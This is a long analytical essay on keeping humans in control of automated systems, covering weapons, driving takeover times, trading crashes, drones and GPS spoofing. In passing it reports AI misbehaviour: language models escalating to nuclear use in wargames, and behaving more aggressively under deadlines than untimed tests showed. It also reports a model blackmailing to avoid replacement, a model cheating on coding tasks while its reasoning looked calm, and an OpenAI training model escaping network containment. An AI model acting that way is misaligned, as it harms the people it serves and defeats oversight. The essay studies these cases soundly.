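Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, complained that the report was full of unsupported claims about what machines can't do. It asked how well soldiers usually understand the intentions of the people in front of them, and how Human Rights Watch could know that a robot never would. This objection is stronger now than in 2012, because AI models can often describe what the people in a picture are doing and why. But it doesn't answer the argument about the ruler, because a robot that understood that the crowd was peaceful might still fire if its owner had built it to obey.

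Some of Arkin's evidence fits the argument for compassion. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the opportunity. He also cites a study in which half of the pilots of one type of fighter plane in the Korean War never fired their guns. Arkin presents these figures to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but they could equally be evidence that most people don't want to kill. I wouldn't rely much on them for either argument, because historians have found little sign that Marshall collected his figure systematically, and a soldier who doesn't fire may just be taking cover.

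While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a fascist. Philosophers call these "naked soldier" cases. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) use them to argue that something that matters can stop people even when they weren't looking for it. They think nobody could train a targeting system on every such factor.

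Orwell's enemy was a lawful target, so Arkin's comparison leaves something out. If the test is obedience to the laws of war, a robot that shoots the man passes, and Orwell gets no credit for sparing him. People can dispute whether that mercy was good, since the man may have gone on to kill one of Orwell's comrades. But a person who thinks it was good wants something from soldiers that a perfectly law-abiding robot wouldn't provide.

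Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee this restraint either. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and emotional stress use up and rest restores, so a commander late in a long battle may have little of it left. Distance may also weaken compassion. Arkin describes operators in Nevada who controlled aircraft bombing Afghanistan and Iraq, and fears that technology lets them kill without feeling that they are killing people. Someone who approves strikes from another continent has less reason to be afraid than the crew of the Vincennes had, but she may never see a detail, such as a man holding up his trousers, that might make her hold back.

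### What Stanislav Petrov's decision shows

The most famous case of a person overruling an alarm occurred on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he could not prove it because ground radar would need several more minutes to detect any missiles. None arrived, and the satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

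Petrov gave reasons for doubting the missile warning besides the "funny feeling in my gut" he described to the *Washington Post* in 1999, which people often cite as proof that a machine would have started a nuclear war. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, since five would do limited damage and invite a devastating reply. He knew that the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Other operators had found no visible sign of a launch.

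An engineer could have written each of these reasons into a program. One rule might have treated any report of fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful until radar confirmed it. The computer had no such rule because its designers hadn't thought of it or hadn't wanted it. So the case supports having someone who can use knowledge the designers left out more than it supports the value of emotion.

Feeling may still have mattered, because by his own account Petrov thought the chances of a real attack were about even. At even odds, the decision depends on which mistake would be worse. His country would lose a few minutes of warning if he dismissed a real attack, but he might help start a nuclear war if he confirmed a false one. Dread of the second mistake is one way people give it more weight, although a program could do the same with a numerical weight.

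Petrov, like the crew of the Vincennes, interpreted doubtful data in light of what he expected, and his expectation happened to be right. If the United States had begun an attack with five missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a true warning. His job was to report, not to launch, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as real. Most of what we know about his thinking comes from interviews he gave many years later.

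### Whether machines are unemotional

Arkin could assume that robots have no emotions unless someone builds them in. That still holds for a missile's guidance program. It is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing, including many descriptions of frightened, proud and desperate people.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose a move that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 options, described in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale where 450 marked the first use of tactical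 nuclear weapons (smaller, battlefield weapons) and 1,000 marked all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Actual nuclear use was also common. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a move that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

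GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and the median of its highest moves was 175. In games with a fixed last turn, that median was 900, and the model used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches. An evaluator who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

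A person who behaved like this might be panicking, but cold calculation could also explain it. If the game ends on turn 20 and defeat is final, a losing player has very little to lose from a desperate gamble on turn 19. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of each scenario. The models were playing leaders with assigned personalities, including a risk-taking one, and no people played the same games for comparison. Payne does cite a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues as finding that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

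The games give clearer evidence against Arkin's hope that machines would avoid scenario fulfillment. Without deadlines, GPT-5.2 kept forecasting that its opponents would be more restrained than they were, even as the evidence against this built up. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns. On the final turn, Gemini cited that record and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one. Neither result requires fear, since a system can also hold on to a mistaken expectation for other reasons, such as giving too much weight to past behaviour.

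Behaviour in a game can't settle whether a model contains anything like an emotion, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence. In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire for people, scored from 20 to 80. Its average score was about 31 normally, 68 after it processed accounts of traumatic events, and 44 when relaxation exercises followed the accounts. This shows that upsetting text changes a model's answers about anxiety, as one might expect from a program that continues text in a similar tone.

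In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that they had identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to 171 emotion words. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns and watched what the model did. In one test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the person responsible. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of trials. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" raised that rate, and strengthening the one for "calm" lowered it.

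The experiment doesn't show that Claude feels desperate. This may not matter much for the choice between people and machines, because the pattern changed the model's behaviour roughly as desperation changes a person's. Engineers can measure such a pattern and turn it down, which they can't do to a sailor. But the officers on the Vincennes could hear their colleague shouting, while a supervisor who sees only a model's output may get no such warning. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern during programming tasks, the model cheated more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

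## Delay: slow people and runaway speed

Even a calm, attentive person needs time to act, sometimes more than the situation allows. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver watches a film, and it sounds a chime to ask her to take over because its software can't handle the roadworks ahead. She has to look up, work out what is wrong, get her hands and feet back to the controls, and decide whether to steer or brake. The takeover time is the time from the request to her first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) counts turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees, or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%, as such an input. Just grabbing the wheel doesn't count, because people may do that by reflex.

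Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. A car travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) covers about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. If the driver then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres a second every second, the car needs another 64 metres to stop.

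The range is so wide partly because the experiments gave drivers different tasks. The 19.79-second average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown, so many of them probably took their time. In another experiment, drivers who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Almost all the studies used simulators. For real roads, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. But those were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

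### The takeover buffer and the slowest drivers

A car that asks for help has to allow some time before it gives up control or reaches the hazard. The takeover buffer is that allowance minus the takeover time. A driver who needs 3 seconds and gets 7 has a buffer of 4 seconds. One who needs 8 has a buffer of −1, which means that she is too late. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found these averages for the four most common allowances:

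| Time allowed | Average takeover time | Average buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time, but their buffers, the time left over, still grew. All four average buffers are positive, though a positive buffer doesn't always leave enough time to stop. A driver who takes 5 of her 7 seconds has 2 seconds left, or 60 metres at motorway speed, but the car needs 64 metres to stop.

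The average also hides the slow drivers, who matter most here. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Two groups of drivers could both average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second in the first group and 2 seconds in the second. If the times follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for data with a long tail, about 3 in 1,000 drivers in the first group and about 45 in 1,000 in the second will need more than 7 seconds. The second group has 16 times as many late drivers even though its typical driver is slightly faster (a median of 2.5 seconds against 2.8). To reduce the second group's late drivers to 3 in 1,000, the car would have to allow over 13 seconds, so its sensors would have to recognise the hazard 400 metres away instead of 210.

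Zhang and colleagues found that the average and standard deviation of takeover times rise together, so whatever slows the average driver probably also lengthens the tail. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They responded faster to a warning that made a sound or vibrated than to one that only appeared on a display. They were also faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, which is a reason to distrust the averages, since a car's owner may go months before her first request.

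Allowing much more time doesn't fully solve the problem, because drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and beyond some point the extra seconds hardly improve safety. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend a small positive buffer that adapts to the driver and the situation. To set one, the car would have to predict how long its driver will need, and slow drivers are presumably the hardest to predict.

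### How delay makes control unstable

Delay can make a single action late. When a person has to keep correcting a machine, it can also make each correction increase the error it was meant to remove. In an unfamiliar shower, for example, someone finds the water cold and turns the tap, but nothing changes for several seconds because the warmer water is still in the pipe. They turn it further, get scalded, and then turn it too far back.

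Duane McRuer, an American control engineer, and his colleagues studied the same problem in pilots during the 1960s. They found that pilots adapt to whatever aircraft they are flying, so that pilot and aircraft together follow roughly the same simple rule, known as the crossover model:

rate of change of the error now = −ω × (the error τ seconds ago)

Here τ is the total delay, including the pilot's reaction time and any lag in the equipment. The number ω is the crossover frequency, in radians per second, and it measures how vigorously the pilot corrects. (A full cycle is 2π radians, or 360 degrees.)

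Suppose the error swings back and forth at the crossover frequency. Corrections take time to build up, which puts their effect a quarter of a cycle behind the swing even without any delay. The delay adds a further lag of ω × τ radians. If the two lags together reach half a cycle, a push meant to oppose the swing arrives when the swing has reversed, and so adds to it. That leaves room for one more quarter of a cycle, so control is stable only while

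ω × τ < π/2, or about 1.57.

Engineers call the unused part of that quarter-cycle the phase margin. A pilot who corrects at 3 radians per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds has a lag of 0.9 radians, or 52 degrees, which leaves a margin of about 38 degrees. A disturbance then shrinks by about 85% in each cycle. If she makes the same corrections to the same aircraft over a remote link that adds 0.25 seconds, the lag becomes 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 radians, or 95 degrees, which leaves no margin. Each swing is then about 15% larger than the one before, and the swings double in size about every 11 seconds.

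The pilot can fix this by correcting more slowly. At about 1.6 radians per second, the product returns to 0.9 and she regains her 38 degrees. But she then takes almost twice as long to remove any error, which is acceptable in level flight at high altitude but much less so when landing in a gusty wind.

Some remote links have longer delays. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. The picture makes that trip to reach the pilot, and her command makes it to reach the aircraft, adding about half a second in total. For this reason the US Air Force long relied on crews near the runway to land its Predator and Reaper drones, and handed control to distant crews once the drones were in the air. Distant crews can also avoid the problem by giving a height and a heading to an autopilot, whose own control loop doesn't pass through the satellite.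 This is the supervisory control that Sheridan described.

McRuer's model applies to someone continually correcting an error she can see, not to a captain deciding whether to fire. It also leaves out anticipation, such as when a driver begins to turn the wheel before a bend. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes the same ability in industrial plants. An experienced operator changes the output with a few well-judged actions, without needing to wait for the result of each one, while a beginner's output swings around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching automation may make the process swing when he takes over.

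### Failures that are too fast for a person

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, was writing about factories and power stations, where a person usually has to find out what has gone wrong before acting. Operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't get that time.

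Bainbridge recommends handling failures differently depending on how fast they develop. The plant should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Otherwise, a person can handle the shutdown if the process can safely run for several minutes while they think. With less time, operators may be able to gain some by using responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. This takes regular training on a realistic simulator, and it works only for failures that someone foresaw. If the emergency needs more separate actions than a person can perform in time, the plant should carry out some of them automatically.

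Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed", for failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant. Her example of such a fast process is a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. The same reasoning supports airbags and the system on some US fighter jets that pulls the aircraft up just before it would hit the ground.

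This rule excludes what companies often propose when they can't make their automation reliable, which is to have a person watch it. That adds nothing if the failure is over before the person can respond. The rule also requires the automation to be reliable as well as fast. MCAS on the 737 MAX was fast and automatic, but it was not reliable.

### The Flash Crash

A person's slowness also limits how quickly mistakes accumulate. Someone who buys shares by telephone can place only a few wrong orders before a colleague notices. A program can place thousands in that time, and other programs may respond to them before anyone checks.

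On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

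The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of similar size, the firm had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that way, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

The 9% rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program aimed to sell 900 in the next. High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another, which raised the volume. If the volume reached 50,000, the program aimed to sell 4,500, even if there were no more real buyers than before. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than when they started.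 The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. A human trader who spent ten of those last 14 seconds working out what was happening would have had four left to respond.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise. Nobody can be certain that the pause caused the recovery, because there was no similar market without a pause to compare. But five seconds is a long time for trading programs, and those that were buying could place orders while nobody could sell.

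Pauses also did harm that afternoon. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop if prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. This was sensible for each firm, but the exchanges stayed open during these checks, and the remaining sellers found almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

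The exchange argued that the regulators gave too much weight to the one large seller, whose contracts made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel to push the price down, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The cause of the fall is still disputed, but the large seller's rule to sell faster as volume rose is a clear example of a loop with no human delay.

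### Knight Capital

The Flash Crash involved thousands of firms, but on 1 August 2012 a single program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. The SEC described the failure in an order against the company in October 2013.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, staff installed new code on the eight servers that ran it, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. Originally, it stopped once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

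When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server turned Power Peg on, and it kept sending orders without counting them. In 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. A clerk who misread the same orders and made a trade every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in that time. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

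People were on the loop throughout but couldn't intervene effectively. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody had designed these messages as alarms and staff didn't generally read them. During the 45 minutes, staff guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too. With a few more minutes to think and no losses mounting, staff might well have noticed that only one server was malfunctioning.

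The account that collected these unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. Its positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted after about one second. Bainbridge's rule applies here because a person could have chosen the limit months earlier but couldn't have enforced it in time.

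### Trading halts

Exchanges have responded by putting some of the delay back. Since 2013, American markets have stopped trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Earlier versions of these "circuit breakers" date from 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but the Flash Crash wasn't quite deep enough to trigger those in force at the time. Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares, and later replaced these with price bands. If a share gets stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

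An automatic rule starts the halt because a person would be too slow. During the halt, programs can't respond to one another's trades, and people have time to find out whether prices fell because of news or a fault, cancel orders they no longer want, and arrange the money to buy. A market-wide halt also avoids the problem of May 2010, when careful firms withdrew and trading went on without them.

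Halts can backfire, though. In January 2016 China began pausing trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ending it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, and after the pause it reached 7% in about a minute. Investors probably saw that the second limit was close and rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four days. The American limits are further apart, at 7% and 13%, and in March 2020 the market reached the first on four days but never the second. The wider gap may have helped, but governments and central banks were also trying to calm the markets that month.

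A halt also has to respond to the right measurement. Most of the 154 stocks Knight traded by mistake moved less than 10%, so a halt triggered only by large price changes would have missed much of the damage. A limit on Knight's own positions would have caught the mistaken trading in every stock at once.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI companies now face a version of the same problem, because their models can issue commands much faster than staff can read them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the jobs the company's models run for research. OpenAI says the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job, and also stops the output if the system itself goes down.

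The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The shared system that runs models checks whether a model may continue but saves the answer for a short time, so a job can keep running on an old permission after someone has withdrawn it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The stop is built into the shared system, so it works even if a researcher forgets to write one into a program.

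At Knight's average rate of loss, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million instead of $460 million. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows how much time can pass before and after that decision. A model in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

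If the person had ordered a halt on seeing the alert, and the new system had carried it out in 35 seconds, the episode would have lasted less than 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would save only about 3% of the remaining time, while faster detection could save most of it.

The decision itself can take longer than three minutes if the alert is hard to interpret. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule that OpenAI halts a job if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. This is safer than letting the job continue by default, but 30 minutes is about 50 times as long as 35 seconds.

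How much can happen in the 35 seconds depends on how many agents are running. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each of that many agents issued one command every five seconds, they would issue 70,000 commands before the halt took effect. This hardly matters for calculations on a sealed computer, because the company can throw the results away. But a halt can't recall a message that has already been sent outside the company, just as stopping the router at Knight didn't get rid of the billions of dollars in shares it had already bought.

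## Disruption: lost operators, lost links and deceived machines

A system that has to wait for a person's decision has two extra parts that can fail, the person and the connection to them. If the operator faints or the radio link fails, the system gets no answer rather than a late one.

Suppose a machine works 99.9% of the time, its link to the operator 98%, and the operator is at her post and fit to act 95%. If these failures are independent and the system needs all three parts, it is available for

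0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.930, or 93% of the time.

Now suppose the machine runs by itself and the operator takes over only when it fails. The operator and the link are both available 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of the time, and the system is down only when the machine and this backup fail together. Its availability is

1 − 0.001 × (1 − 0.931) ≈ 0.9999, or 99.99%.

| Arrangement | Hours lost in a year |
|---|---|
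| The system needs machine, link and operator | 613 |
| The machine works alone | 9 |
| The operator is a backup for the machine | 0.6 |

The same operator adds about 600 hours of downtime in one arrangement and removes about eight in the other. Improving the machine would hardly help the first arrangement, because even a perfect machine would raise availability to only 93.1%.

Real failures are often not independent. If a tenth of the machine's failures also cut the link, as a storm or a power cut might, the downtime with a backup more than doubles, to 1.4 hours. The calculation also assumes that the operator notices the machine's failure at once and can do its job. "Available" only means that the system is running, so a machine following false data counts as available.

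### Helios Airways Flight 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens and Prague. A few hours earlier, engineers had switched its pressure control from automatic to manual to test the cabin for leaks, and they didn't switch it back. AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), the official Greek investigation, concluded that the pilots then missed the setting in three rounds of checks. Neither pilot knew that the cabin pressure now depended on them. In automatic mode, a second pressure controller would have taken over if the first failed.

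A warning horn sounded as the aircraft climbed through 12,000 feet. The horn also warned of an incorrect take-off setting, and the pilots apparently mistook it for that warning, according to the FAA's *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522*. The captain radioed the airline about a cooling fault. When an engineer asked him to confirm that the pressure panel was on automatic, the captain asked where the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment were. Lack of oxygen (hypoxia) impairs judgment early, and the person affected is often the least likely to recognise it. The captain's last radio contact ended 13 minutes after take-off.

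For almost two and a half hours, the autopilot flew the aircraft with nobody in control. It levelled off at 34,000 feet, followed the programmed route to Athens, flew over the airport, and began circling in a holding pattern. It never descended, because an autopilot of this kind needs a pilot to select a lower altitude. Greek fighter pilots who flew alongside saw the first officer slumped over the controls. At 11:49 local time they saw a man sit down in the captain's seat, whom the FAA describes as a flight attendant with a British commercial pilot's licence. The left engine ran out of fuel about a minute later. At 12:03 the aircraft hit a hillside, and all 121 people on board died.

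Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can land if the other collapses. This works well for heart attacks, which rarely strike both pilots on the same flight. Thin air disabled both Helios pilots within minutes, so the second pilot provided no backup, just as a second sensor provides none if it ices up along with the first.

The accident also shows why it matters what a system does by default when the person doesn't respond. The 737 kept following its last instructions. That kept everyone in the air for hours, which might have saved them if a pilot had recovered, but it couldn't finish the flight.

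### Garmin's automatic landing system

Autoland, made by the aircraft electronics company Garmin, has a more useful default. It can take control of certain small aircraft, choose an airport, radio air traffic control and land. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin pressure falls too low.

On 20 December 2025, Autoland handled a real emergency from start to finish for the first time. A King Air turboprop with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged. A computer-generated voice announced "pilot incapacitation" on the control tower's frequency and named the runway the plane would use, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*. Controllers kept other aircraft away and sent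 rescue vehicles, and Autoland landed the plane safely near Denver.

The announcement was wrong. The charter company told FlightGlobal that both pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system in control. They were in cloud and ice above mountains, they didn't know why the pressure had failed, and Autoland couldn't hand back only part of the work. The machine was therefore flying with people as the backup, which was the better arrangement in the availability calculation. The false announcement did little harm, since treating two healthy pilots as unconscious disrupts an airport for perhaps an hour. AOPA found it unclear why the pilots made no radio calls of their own, which would have corrected the announcement.

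One landing is weak evidence that Autoland is reliable, since a system that failed in half of all emergencies would have an even chance of passing its first. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October that this was still the only recorded activation outside tests. No Autoland flight has yet rescued people whose pilot really was unconscious. But for people in that situation, the alternative is usually worse than an imperfect machine. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger landed a King Air safely after the pilot's cardiac arrest, but few passengers could do that.

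### Lost links

People who fly drones from the ground can lose control of the aircraft even when they are well themselves. In *The unseen hand*, Marchbank quotes Alan Hobbs, who studies human factors at NASA's Ames Research Center, as warning that no radio link works all the time. Designers therefore program larger drones to respond sensibly when the link fails, such as by flying home.

That default helps only if it starts. In August 2021 an American Global Hawk had been flying for 14 hours when its control station in North Dakota locked up. If the aircraft had lost contact, it would have flown home by itself and descended. But the pilot, who could no longer control it, left the link connected. The aircraft stayed too high, missed the runway and crashed. Air Force investigators concluded that cutting the link would have put it on a normal approach.

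In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Their most common strike weapon is a small drone that an operator steers into a target while watching a video feed. Jamming often blocks the signal during the final approach, because forces protect their most valuable targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. It estimates that around 10 to 20% of drones reach their target, rising to 70 to 80% with onboard guidance. The operator still finds and confirms the target, but the guided drone flies the final approach by itself, even if the link is lost.

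According to the same report, forces use one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly agree with the success rates. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a hit takes 1/p attempts on average, which is five to ten at the lower rates and about 1.3 at 75%.

These figures do not come from a trial, though, and some of the people interviewed sell the guidance systems. CSIS counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so a guided drone may count as successful without destroying its target. The lower figures also include every kind of failure: clumsy steering, hills that block the signal, pictures that arrive seconds late, and even jamming by the operator's own side. Highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, and the success rate with onboard guidance is roughly double that. Part of the larger gain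 for other operators comes from compensating for inexperience rather than for a broken link.

Armies can also keep the person and protect the link. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the operator's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army, describes cables and onboard guidance as two responses to the same jamming. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that cable drones now make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Ukraine as a whole relies on cable much less than Russia does, according to the Kyiv Independent. Cable drones also depend on a supply of cable, and the newspaper reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both buy most of theirs from China. The price of a 50-kilometre spool has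 risen from about $300 to about $2,500, it reports, while an ordinary radio drone can cost $350.

The extent to which onboard guidance has replaced the operator is changing quickly. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described systems trained for narrow jobs such as navigating without satellites and homing on a target. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, judged that AI still could not fully replace the operator. But Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that guide themselves, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, which is what Human Rights Watch wanted to ban in 2012. Jamming pushes both armies in this direction, because a weapon that needs no link can keep working when links are jammed.

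### False signals

A machine that works without a person depends entirely on its own sensors. If a satellite receiver places an aircraft 500 metres east of its true position, the autopilot will steer the aircraft 500 metres west of the planned track, where the measured position matches the plan. A more precise autopilot would hold the aircraft closer to this wrong track.

In 2013 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas fed false satellite signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission, and gradually shifted its apparent position. No alarm sounded, and the electronic chart showed the yacht on a straight course while its wake curved behind it.

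A person on the bridge has evidence that a satellite receiver lacks, such as the sight of the ship's wake. In June 2017 the master of the tanker Atria, off the Russian port of Novorossiysk, found his satellite receiver placing the ship at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. He checked his equipment and then called nearby ships. At least 20 had the same problem, and their tracking signals put all of them at the airport. A program that only checked whether its receiver had a strong signal might have accepted the position, but the master knew it was wrong because his ship was afloat.

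Airline crews now meet such interference routinely. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that false satellite signals affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August. Crews have fallen back on ground-based radio beacons or asked controllers to direct them. The false signals make this harder because they can also upset the aircraft's clock, set off warnings of terrain that isn't there, and corrupt the inertial system, a backup that tracks position from the aircraft's own movements. Many inertial systems take corrections from the satellite receiver, so they can pick up its errors.

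Sometimes the right response to disruption is to abandon the task. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back to Helsinki because of interference with satellite navigation, which the airport's approaches relied on. Finnair suspended the route for about a month until the airport had an alternative. Machines can also depend on outside equipment, as Waymo's driverless cars did when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025.

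People aboard may not notice when a navigation system loses its signal. In June 1995 the cable to the satellite antenna on the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver began estimating the position from speed and heading, with only a small notice on its display, and the autopilot steered by the estimates. The officers had radar and a second radio navigation system but did not use them to check the position. The error grew by about half a mile an hour, too slowly to look wrong at any one moment. After about 34 hours, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course, with 1,509 people on board.

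*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) calls automation "brittle" if it hides a growing problem until it suddenly fails. Its example is an unmanned boat holding its position while seaweed fouls its propeller. The boat stays in place by adding engine power. If it has 30% of its power in reserve and loses 5% an hour to the seaweed, everything seems normal for six hours, and then the boat starts to drift. Cowen and Williams want the boat to report how hard it is compensating and how fast that is rising, which would give a supervisor hours of warning.

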